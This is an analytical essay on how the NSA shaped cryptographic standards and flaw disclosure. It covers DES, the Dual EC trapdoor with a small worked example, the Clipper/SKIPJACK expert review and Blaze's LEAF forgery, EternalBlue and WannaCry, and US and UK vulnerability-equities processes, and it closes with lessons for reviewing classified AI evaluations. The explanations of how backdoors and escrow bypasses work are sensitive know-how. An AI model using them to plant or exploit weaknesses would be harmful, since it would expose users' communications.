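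Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had been working on differential cryptanalysis since 1988. At first it was faster than trying every key only for versions of DES with up to fifteen rounds. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, added the last round without lowering the probability the attack relied on. They did this by choosing batches of messages in which some pairs were certain to have the right difference after round one. Their attack, the first published one to break the full cipher faster than an exhaustive search, needs about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages. A simple test discards more than 99.9 per cent of the resulting ciphertexts, and analysing the rest takes about as much work as 2<sup>37</sup> encryptions. Trying every key takes 2<sup>55</sup> encryptions, because a symmetry in DES halves the search.

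### What the designers had known

Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained the S-boxes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of the team's rules was that, for any input difference, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker's guess at the output difference would be right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced differences to spread, so that along most chains the attacker would need an average of at least 1.6 such guesses per round to be right. The team had also written a special rule to make the attacker's most promising chain, the one Biham and Shamir used, as unlikely as possible.

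The defence worked. An attacker would have to make the target encrypt more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith reasonably calls infeasible. Tables filled at random would have been much weaker.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which works against many ciphers, and so reduced the American lead in codebreaking. Coppersmith wrote partly to answer the old suspicion of a trapdoor. His account of the S-boxes is convincing because anyone can now check the tables against the rules.

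The silence lasted about sixteen years and left people who used ciphers other than DES at risk. The Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL without knowing what IBM knew. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version by comparing encryptions of related messages, and in 1990 Sean Murphy publicly used the full method on FEAL. Biham and Shamir then applied it to a series of other ciphers. Until then, anyone who relied on those ciphers was exposed to whoever knew the method, which from the NSA's point of view was the reason for keeping it secret.

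The secret knowledge also had gaps. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than differential cryptanalysis and doesn't require the attacker to choose that text. One of IBM's design rules happened to give some protection against it. A stronger version of the rule would have given more, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, it was not among the criteria. The public record does not settle whether the NSA had not thought of the attack or had not told IBM about it.

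### The key that was too short

Outsiders could argue about the key without access to any secrets, because they needed only the number of keys and the price and speed of chips. At a workshop in August 1976, officials said that a search with the National Bureau of Standards' existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that a purpose-built machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The bureau accepted in its report that a one-day machine would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990.

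In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, showed that it had built such a machine for less than $250,000. EFF wanted to rebut government claims that breaking a single DES message would take months and multimillion-dollar networks of computers. Its machine tried 88 billion keys a second and won a public contest in 56 hours. That was faster than the average of four and a half days given by Dr. Dobb's, because the machine found the key after searching 24.8 per cent of the possibilities, according to Clayton. At that speed a 64-bit key would have taken about three years to find on average, and the 48-bit key that the NSA wanted would have taken 25 minutes.

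Five weeks earlier Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, had denied that the FBI could crack DES. He may have been right about the FBI. But EFF relied on a survey that found DES in 466 American and 281 foreign products, whose users had been hearing for twenty years that the key was long enough. The Senate committee's estimate of five to ten years was fair, but the government went on supporting DES until 2004.

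Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later examined these events for NIST, found no technical reason for the short key, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. He thought it an early sign of the NSA's "mixed motives". His assessment appears in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT). Another contributor, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, pointed out that cutting Lucifer's 128-bit key to 56 bits had made DES easier to build with the chips of the day. That could explain a reduction from 128, but it is a weak reason for going from 64 to 56. The NSA seems to have made the cipher as strong as it could against clever attacks, which other governments might also discover, while keeping the key short enough to be searched by very large computers, of which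 it had the most.

### The trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA's help with DES had mostly benefited the standard's users, and NIST kept taking the agency's advice. In 2003 the NSA contributed a random number generator, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual EC), to a standard that NIST was helping to write.

Computers need random numbers to make keys. They collect a little true randomness from unpredictable events in the hardware and use a generator to produce many more numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, so the outputs must not reveal it. Some outputs are public, because when a browser opens a secure connection, the server sends it an unencrypted random number and then uses the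 same generator to make the secret key.

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve. These are pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by 3 means adding three copies of it. A computer can multiply a point by an enormous number very quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to look at the starting point and the result and recover the number. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the current state is *s*, then

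output = the *x* of *sQ*, without its first 16 bits

next state = the *x* of *sP*

The points are related. For some number *d*,

*P* = *dQ*

The mathematics of the curve guarantees that *d* exists. A stranger who has only *P* and *Q* cannot find it. But whoever made *Q* by multiplying *P* by a number of their own choosing can work out *d* at once. That person can take the point *sQ* behind an output and multiply it by *d*:

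*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The *x* of *sP* is the next state, so a single output is enough to predict everything that follows.

The whole attack can be shown on a tiny curve, *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + 2*x* + 2, where only remainders after division by 17 are kept. Suppose *Q* is (5, 1) and the secret *d* is 3, so *P* = 3*Q* = (10, 6). A user's generator in state 2 computes 2*Q* = (6, 3), outputs 6, and moves to the *x* of 2*P* = (16, 13), which is 16. An eavesdropper who knows *d* sees only the 6. The points on the curve with *x* = 6 are (6, 3) and (6, 14). Multiplying them by 3 gives (16, 13) and (16, 4), so the new state is 16 either way. The eavesdropper can now compute 16*Q* = (10, 11) and predict that the user's next random number will be 10. On a curve this small anyone could find *d* by trying the 18 possibilities, but the standard's smallest curve has about 2<sup>256</sup>.

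The real generator leaves off 16 bits, so the attacker has to try all 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values for them. About half of these don't give a point on the curve. Each of the others gives a possible next state, and the attacker checks whether the output from that state would match the bytes that come next.

### Warnings before and after publication

The standard went through a committee of the American finance industry before NIST adopted it, and people on that committee noticed the problem early. In October 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a colleague in industry, where *Q* had come from. Johnson replied that *Q* was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that *Q* could have been generated so that nobody had the private key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later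 that he had not seen why this mattered. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the emails, along with notes in which Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" to check a passage on the generator's security because he had reached the limit of his competence. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time.

Two Certicom employees had worked out the trapdoor by January 2005 and described it in a patent application. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that the Defense Department already had devices that used them, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added instructions for generating new points but advised against it, and refused to certify products that didn't use the NSA's points.

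In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that the outputs were not properly random, and two researchers in Eindhoven strengthened the result in May. A generator that fails such tests would normally be rejected. The obvious repair was to drop many more bits of each output, which would also have closed the trapdoor because an attacker would have had far too many missing bits to guess. The NSA said the repair was unnecessary. NIST accepted this and published the standard in June. Felten thinks the trapdoor might explain the NSA's answer.

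A revision in March 2007 also made an attack easier. The 2006 version let users mix extra data into the state before each request, which often broke the link between an output and the next state. The revised version restored the link by updating the state once more at the end of each request. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014), a page by several cryptographers, suggests that NIST added the extra data without knowing about the trapdoor and that the NSA then got NIST to make the change, but no published document confirms this.

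The wider public learned of the trapdoor in August 2007, from a short talk at a cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson replaced *Q* with a point of their own, for which they knew the secret number. In every trial, they could determine the state from 32 bytes of output. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a trapdoor, and that they did not know whether the designer had the secret number for the official points.

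Outsiders could verify that the points might hide a trapdoor, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had the key to it without knowing where *Q* came from. A blog discussion, *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), contains both an outburst against the NSA and the reply that a trapdoor was unlikely. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, left the question open but advised people not to use the generator "under any circumstances" and wrote that NIST and the NSA had "some explaining to do". NIST, which had had Johnson's email in its files for three years, replied that it had no evidence that anyone possessed the secret number and would therefore keep the generator in the standard.

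Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that, since it was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But more than fifty certified products included it, and it was the default in BSAFE, a widely sold software library from RSA Security.

### The 2013 disclosures and the replies

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on NSA documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described a programme called SIGINT Enabling, which aimed to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found, and that the agency had privately called its campaign for the standard "a challenge in finesse".

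Within days NIST told the public to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that RSA also warned developers against using Dual EC, its own default. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. NIST (2014) reports that it had removed Dual EC from the draft standard by October 2014.

None of this proves that the NSA kept *d*. Only the number itself or a confession could do that, and neither has been made public. The experts who reviewed the case for NIST reached different conclusions. Ron Rivest, the R in RSA, thought the trapdoor "almost certain" and Felten thought it "highly likely". Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the generator, but he wrote that the leaked claims had not been confirmed as far as he knew, and he listed many failings by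 NIST. The case for a trapdoor is strong because so many choices suggest one: the secret origin of *Q*, the ban on discussing a safer method, the certification rule, the refusal to drop more bits, and the payment to RSA. Each choice has an innocent explanation, but all of those explanations would have to be true for there to be no trapdoor.

The fullest public reply from the NSA's side came from Richard George, technical director of its defensive branch until 2011. In a talk in May 2014 he said that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, that he had expected nobody else to use anything so slow and ugly, and that NIST had been free to let others choose their own points. He also said that nobody had met his challenge to critics to make their own points and carry out the attack in real life. Bernstein and colleagues, with a larger team, had done so in a paper posted the month before.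 They put their own points into four software libraries and attacked secure web connections. With a cluster of 16 processors they broke one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and another in about an hour. Microsoft's library took between one and three hours. As of July 2015 Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the certification rule, Johnson's instructions or the payment.

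NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, said that the institute "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". His staff told the reviewers that they had trusted the NSA too much, had got used to deciding things within a small group, and had not recorded objections properly. When the possibility of a trapdoor came up, they had asked themselves, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?", when they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could have one. In *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey (2014) told a conference that NIST had had many reasons to reject or change the generator.

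### The review of NIST's dependence on the NSA

The reviewers were seven experts from universities, companies and another standards body. They wrote separate reports, with about a month between their first call and their first reports. The NSA sent nobody to the main meeting, and the panel could see NIST's correspondence with the agency only after the agency had cleared it. Vint Cerf of Google praised NIST for giving the panel completely open access, but Rivest and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven wrote that they had not worked from the source documents. Preneel therefore concluded only that NIST had been negligent, and said he could not tell whether it had been complicit.

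They also looked at the written agreement between the two agencies. The 1989 version required a joint working group to review NIST's security techniques before publication to make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies disagreed, either could take the matter to cabinet level, and it could then go to the president. NIST could not act on it until someone decided. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto. The 2010 version kept the review but dropped the escalation procedure. NIST explains that the law requires it to consult agencies such as the NSA but does not oblige it to follow their advice.

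Nobody on the panel wanted NIST to stop taking advice from the NSA. The agency employed more cryptographers than any other organization in the world and had often helped. For instance, it had repaired a flaw in an early NIST hash function (a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file), though it never published its reasons. The advisory board recommended that NIST hire enough experts to judge the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. Rivest suggested a team of about forty. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether any other standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the agency knew. If the NSA would not vouch for a standard, he wanted NIST to replace it unless it had a proof of security.

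Lipner's proposal deals most directly with secret evaluation. Under it, NIST could use a classified NSA assessment of a standard, but should also publish an unclassified assessment with consistent results. He would also ban any component whose origin and effect NIST cannot explain, which would have excluded both Dual EC and the secret SKIPJACK cipher of the 1990s.

NIST could have chosen *Q* for Dual EC by a public random procedure, which Felten notes would have been easy. Choosing the DES S-boxes that way would have removed the suspicion about them but also their protection, because their strength came from careful choice. To explain that choice, the DES designers would have had to publish their rules, which would have revealed the attack the S-boxes were designed to resist. A secret evaluator can offer constants that are better than random ones, but the public has to take this on trust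 until someone rediscovers the reason.

The NSA also generated the elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. It fed starting values, called seeds, into a fixed public procedure, so it could not pick a curve directly. But if it knew of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried a million seeds and submitted one that produced a weak curve. NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried. Preneel reports that most experts believe the curves are sound, and researchers know of no class of weak curves large enough to make such a search practical. Felten still recommended generating new curves from publicly chosen seeds to settle the question.

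NIST already had a better model in the open international competition it had used to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES. Entrants and outsiders attacked the candidates in public, and all the reviewers who discussed the competition thought it had gone well. After the review, NIST (2015) said it had changed its processes and investments, and it completed a revised procedure in March 2016. NIST now requires standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. It had often left out the names of NSA contributors because the agency's prepublication review took too long. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) makes the agreement with the NSA and thousands of pages of emails and meeting notes available to anyone. Most of the emails and notes came out through freedom of information requests, seven years after Shumow and Ferguson had asked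 where *Q* came from.

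## The SKIPJACK review, when outside experts were cleared to examine a secret cipher

In 1993, twenty years before NIST opened its files on Dual EC, the US government proposed that Americans encrypt their phone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. To reassure people about a design it would not publish, the government gave five outside experts access to it and let them report their opinion. Their verdict on the cipher has held up. A researcher with no access to the secret design demonstrated the serious flaw, which was in the system around the cipher.

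### The Clipper chip and its spare key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to a new NSA chip and in return agreed to buy many of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models. Other manufacturers also had a reason to adopt the chip, because they needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption abroad and the government promised to let them export products with the chip freely.

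The White House announced the chip, called Clipper, on 16 April 1993. Its cipher, SKIPJACK, encrypts 64 bits at a time in 32 rounds, with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, the unit key, and the government kept a copy in two parts, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. If the unit key were 1011, for example, the computer that programs the chip might pick the random number 0110 for one agency and give the other 1101, which is the XOR of 0110 and the key. Someone with both parts could XOR them to get 1011, but someone with only one would know nothing about the key, because all sixteen four-bit values would still be possible.

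At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary session key. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), and did not decrypt anything until it received a valid one. The LEAF held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data to detect tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared. Police with a wiretap order would use the family key to read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their parts of the unit key, recover the session key and listen to the call.

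Denning and Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today* that the cipher had to be secret because anyone who knew how SKIPJACK worked could have built a device that used it without the LEAF, and so had the NSA's strong encryption without the wiretap access. The secrecy therefore protected the wiretaps but gave no benefit to callers, who had to take the NSA's word that SKIPJACK contained no trapdoor. Many refused to, and according to EFF (1993), one group sent President Clinton 114 questions about the chip.

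### Five weeks in the summer of 1993

The president had promised to show the cipher's confidential details to "respected experts from outside the government". NIST invited eleven experts, and six declined. Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*, reported that the experts had to obtain a security clearance and speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked.

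The five who accepted were well qualified, and most had some connection to the government or the product. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. David Maher worked for AT&T and was helping to build the chip into its telephone device. Stephen Kent, of the contractor BBN, already knew some of the NSA's ciphers for classified data. Walter Tuchman had worked with the agency on DES while at IBM. Dorothy Denning was a computer scientist at Georgetown University.

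The reviewers met for three days from 21 June 1993 and another three from 19 July, and dated their report 28 July. According to the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), SKIPJACK's designer took them through the whole cipher and explained the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA team that had tried to break it presented the results. Other staff briefed them on the LEAF, how the keys were made and the chip's defences against being taken apart. The reviewers found everyone forthcoming.

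The reviewers also ran their own tests. Brickell specified statistical tests, and Denning ran them on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA, with help from the agency's programmers and suggestions from Martin Hellman. The results showed no correlation between the encrypted text and either the key or the original message. Denning also examined the cipher's structure for weakness to differential cryptanalysis and found no attack faster than trying every key. The reviewers checked that SKIPJACK lacked the symmetry that halves the search for a DES key, and they tried the all-zeros and all-ones keys, which might have been weak. Kent compared the design with the NSA's ciphers for classified data.

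These tests could have exposed a bad cipher, but one with a well-hidden trapdoor would probably have passed, so they could not establish that SKIPJACK was secure. The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, and that they had concentrated instead on how the NSA had evaluated the cipher. The agency had begun designing SKIPJACK in 1987, using much older components. Dozens of its staff had then tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The head of that team told the reviewers that SKIPJACK "can only be broken by brute force".

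The report reached three conclusions:

- Trying every key would not be a significant risk for 30 to 40 years. SKIPJACK's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, and if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to make up the difference.
- There was no significant risk of a faster attack.
- The cipher would remain strong even if its design became public.

The second conclusion rests mostly on the NSA's work. Because the reviewers explained this, a careful reader could tell how much of the conclusion was independent.

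### The flaw in the escrow system

Jim Bidzos, head of RSA Data Security, which sold a competing product, complained before the report came out that its scope was too narrow. He told Gomes that there were "a million other places where you can do some funny business". The reviewers acknowledged in their interim report that the security of a call depended on the whole system, and they promised a final report on the rest of it once the government had finished designing the escrow arrangements. The government adopted the standard in February 1994 without waiting for that final report, which seems never to have appeared. In 1996 the National Academies still cited only the interim one.

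Blaze had no access to SKIPJACK's design. After an NSA team briefed Bell Laboratories, he and a colleague asked, half joking, whether they could post their notes online, and the agency agreed. It then invited him to its headquarters and lent him a prototype plug-in computer card, intended for e-mail and files, that contained a more advanced version of the chip. It also agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

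Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, examined how the chip made sure that people sent a genuine LEAF. The card rejected a valid LEAF when he changed single bits of it, and it also rejected a LEAF from an earlier session. But a receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it cannot tell whether the LEAF contains the right session key. It can check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A random 128-bit string therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

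The card would test any string that Blaze gave it, so he had a program feed it random ones until it accepted one. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

With 60 cards working at once, the search would take less than 45 seconds. The other person's chip accepts the forged LEAF and decrypts the message as usual. Police who decrypt the LEAF find random bits in place of the serial number and session key.

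Forty-two minutes is too long to wait for a phone call to connect, and Denning and Smid point out that AT&T's telephone device gave users no way to test LEAFs. The delay matters much less for e-mail and stored files, and Blaze built a working file-encryption program that used the method. Two people who both wanted to avoid wiretaps did not need to search for a LEAF, because the recipient could generate a new one and feed it to their own card without the sender having to transmit one.

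The attack didn't expose anyone's messages. Blaze noted that users who got rid of the LEAF were, if anything, safer. The attack defeated only the wiretap access that the government had created the system to provide.

NIST (1994) replied that the technology had still met its "basic design objective". This defense was reasonable for telephones but not for the cards. The NSA planned to make later cards pause or lock after too many bad LEAFs. Blaze had warned that such a limit would let an attacker disable people's cards by injecting noise into their connections. A longer checksum would have been a better fix, but the 128-bit LEAF had no spare bits, and enlarging it would have meant redesigning much of the system.

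Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with pointing out the weakness in an online discussion group on 27 January 1994, eight days before the government adopted the standard. The five reviewers had been briefed on the LEAF the previous summer, but they had put off reporting on that part of the system, so it is unknown whether they noticed the problem. ACM (1994), a report by a panel that included Kent and Denning, described the SKIPJACK review as "limited in scope" and acknowledged that the LEAF flaw had increased scepticism about classified designs in general.

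Blaze sent the NSA a draft and found its staff "extremely good natured" about it. Some AT&T executives could not see why their own laboratory should publish it, but his managers at Bell Laboratories backed him. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. Blaze doubts that he killed Clipper. It required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming cheap, and relied on a database of keys that any spy would want to steal. By early 1996 AT&T had sold at most 15,000 of its telephone devices, some of them without the chip.

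### What open research found in the cipher

The government declassified SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and three others circulated their first observations the next day, after several hours of analysis. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) followed five days later. The group soon found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations would leave a version that a personal computer could break in seconds.

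The strongest result is an attack on SKIPJACK with one of its 32 rounds removed. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) describe it in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, the full version of work they first presented in 1999. The attack uses a variant of differential cryptanalysis that relies on a difference that can never appear instead of a likely one.

SKIPJACK divides each block into four words. If two blocks differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words are always identical after round 16. But two blocks that differ only in the first word after round 28 must have had different fourth words after round 16. So no pair of blocks can meet both conditions, whatever the key.

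The attacker collects many pairs of encrypted messages and works out which keys would make a pair follow this impossible path, since those keys must be wrong. After discarding about seven-eighths of all keys, the attacker tries the rest one by one. The attack takes about 2<sup>78</sup> encryptions, so it is only four times faster than trying all 2<sup>80</sup> keys, and it needs about two million terabytes of memory. Against all 32 rounds, each pair eliminates far fewer keys, and the elimination takes longer than trying every key.

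The reviewers were therefore right that the cipher's security did not depend on keeping its design secret. But they had not said how close it was to being broken, and a margin of one round is thin. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA calculated that margin and judged it sufficient or was simply lucky, because the agency's evaluation remains secret.

Publishing the cipher also had benefits that the review could not provide. Biham and his colleagues used the same technique to improve the best known attacks on two other ciphers, IDEA and Khufu. Another group published attacks on shortened versions of SKIPJACK, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan found mistakes in several of those attacks. Nobody outside the NSA could have corrected the five reviewers in this way before 1998.

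### Clearing outsiders to check an AI test

A classified AI evaluation would be harder to review than SKIPJACK was. SKIPJACK was a single fixed design, and the NSA had decades of experience with similar ciphers. A model's measured hacking ability varies with the test conditions, and measuring it is too new for anyone to have comparable experience. Cleared reviewers would need to run the model themselves, preferably with their own tests and programmers, because they would learn little from the agency's results about what it had failed to try.

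They would also need a broad remit. If a government asked them only whether a model scored above a secret threshold, they could answer correctly without considering whether the threshold makes sense or whether the model's safeguards work. The public might then take their answer as approval of the whole arrangement. If parts of the system are not ready for review, as in 1993, the government could delay its decision until they are.

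Time is a bigger problem for AI, because a model may be obsolete before its reviewers have their clearances. The National Academies committee that studied encryption policy in the mid-1990s received its last clearance about five months after its first meeting. Governments would have to clear a pool of reviewers in advance.

That committee is a better model of independence than the SKIPJACK panel. Its 16 members included Hellman and a retired NSA official, Ann Caracristi, and Congress had ordered the agencies to cooperate. Thirteen members obtained clearances and heard the secret briefings. They tried to ask what a suspicious outsider would have asked, but admitted they could not tell whether an agency had withheld something. The committee then published an entirely unclassified report saying that the secret details were "not particularly relevant to the larger issues" of policy, so officials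 could no longer claim that their critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets.

The SKIPJACK reviewers were also free to publish their conclusions, but for five years readers could not check them. Blaze's readers could follow every step because he had worked from public information and a card that the NSA let him write about. The equivalent for AI would be to give uncleared researchers deep access to the model itself and permission to publish, while a few cleared researchers examine the secret tests. The two groups could help each other. Blaze thanked Kent and Maher, who had seen the secret design, for comments on his paper.

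## EternalBlue and the rules for disclosing software flaws

The earlier cases involved ciphers that the NSA had designed or helped to choose. The agency also finds flaws in other people's software and keeps some of them secret. EternalBlue, the best-known tool it has built from such flaws, broke into Windows computers. The NSA used it for more than five years before someone stole it. In May 2017, other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England.

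### From an NSA tool to WannaCry

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. An attacker who could reach that service could take over the machine without a password or a click from the user. A former NSA employee told the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that using EternalBlue was "like fishing with dynamite". The newspaper also reported that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they kept using it.

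In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The public still does not know who they were or how they got the tools. Once the NSA learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen files, it warned Microsoft, which patched the underlying flaw on 14 March 2017. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but did not mention in its bulletin that someone had stolen a working attack. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

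WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue, and the White House put its damage at about $10 billion.

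Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all family doctors' practices. The auditors identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at over 19,000. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, most of it for repairing computer systems after the attack.

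The health service shared the blame. Its central IT body had told trusts in March and April to install Microsoft's patch, and all the infected trusts had computers that were unpatched or too old to get regular updates. But the trusts had only two months to act. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, the trusts would have had five years, and later versions of Windows would have come without the flaw.

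### How the US government decides

For years the director of the NSA alone decided which flaws the agency disclosed, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* by Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) Healey explains that this arrangement mattered less when the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment, because breaking it put no American company at risk. With the internet, everyone came to use much the same software.

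The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a formal process involving several agencies, dates from 2010. The government kept its existence secret until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects websites. The intelligence agencies denied the report and revealed the process to show that they would have disclosed such a flaw. They did not mention that the process had barely operated for its first three years. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* cites Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that in those years only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only its own. If the NSA was using EternalBlue by early 2012, as "more than five years" implies, it probably first decided to keep the flaw secret without asking anyone else. The public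 record does not show whether the other agencies ever considered the flaw.

The Trump administration published a revised charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The Washington Times (2017) and Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) both linked the release to anger over the stolen tools. The process works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends a description to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
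2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their own work.
3. If they disagree, experts argue the case before a review board, which votes if it cannot reach a consensus. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the software's maker.
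5. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it looks at the decision again every year. If the government learns in the meantime that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw, members have one business day to reconsider.

The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), gives seats to the CIA and the Defense Department, whose delegation includes the NSA. It also gives seats to departments with little interest in hacking, such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy. No member comes from outside the government. The NSA runs the secretariat, so it keeps the records of a process that often reviews the NSA's own requests.

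The board should favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. On the defensive side, members consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the value of the intelligence and whether the agency could get it another way. They also consider relations with companies and allied governments. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who founded the consultancy Luta Security, doubts that anyone can make these judgements reliably. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds it hard to tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain a piece of its code.

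The board does not review flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement or that a foreign government shares under a similar one. The agency must report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded. A seller that wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has a reason to insist on nondisclosure. The exemption therefore tends to cover flaws that other buyers may already have, which are some of the most dangerous to leave unpatched.

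### The British process

GCHQ has three bodies consider each flaw it might keep secret. According to Tech Monitor, the first is a technical panel of experts from across British intelligence, including the NCSC, and the second is an Equity Board that also has members from other parts of government. The third is an oversight committee. They review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

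The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, welcomed the publication of these rules in 2018 but complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that nearly everyone who takes the decisions seems to work in intelligence. Britain does, however, have an outside check that the United States lacks. The watchdog IPCO first examined the decisions at the request of GCHQ's director, and has had a legal duty to do so since December 2022.

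Britain also exempts any flaw that an outside researcher reports to the NCSC from the process. SecurityWeek quotes the centre as saying that such flaws "will be disclosed". Without that promise, a researcher who reported a flaw in good faith might be giving GCHQ a new way to break into computers.

GCHQ does not review flaws that a partner agency has already assessed and then shared, and the American process exempts flaws from foreign governments. A flaw passed between allies may therefore go through only one country's process, run by officials who know their own hospitals and banks better than their ally's.

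### What the published numbers leave out

In spring 2017 the NSA's deputy director, Richard Ledgett, said that the government had historically disclosed "around 90 percent, or a little better" of the flaws it reviewed, according to Pindrop. Healey estimated that the number it kept secret each year was "probably only single digits".

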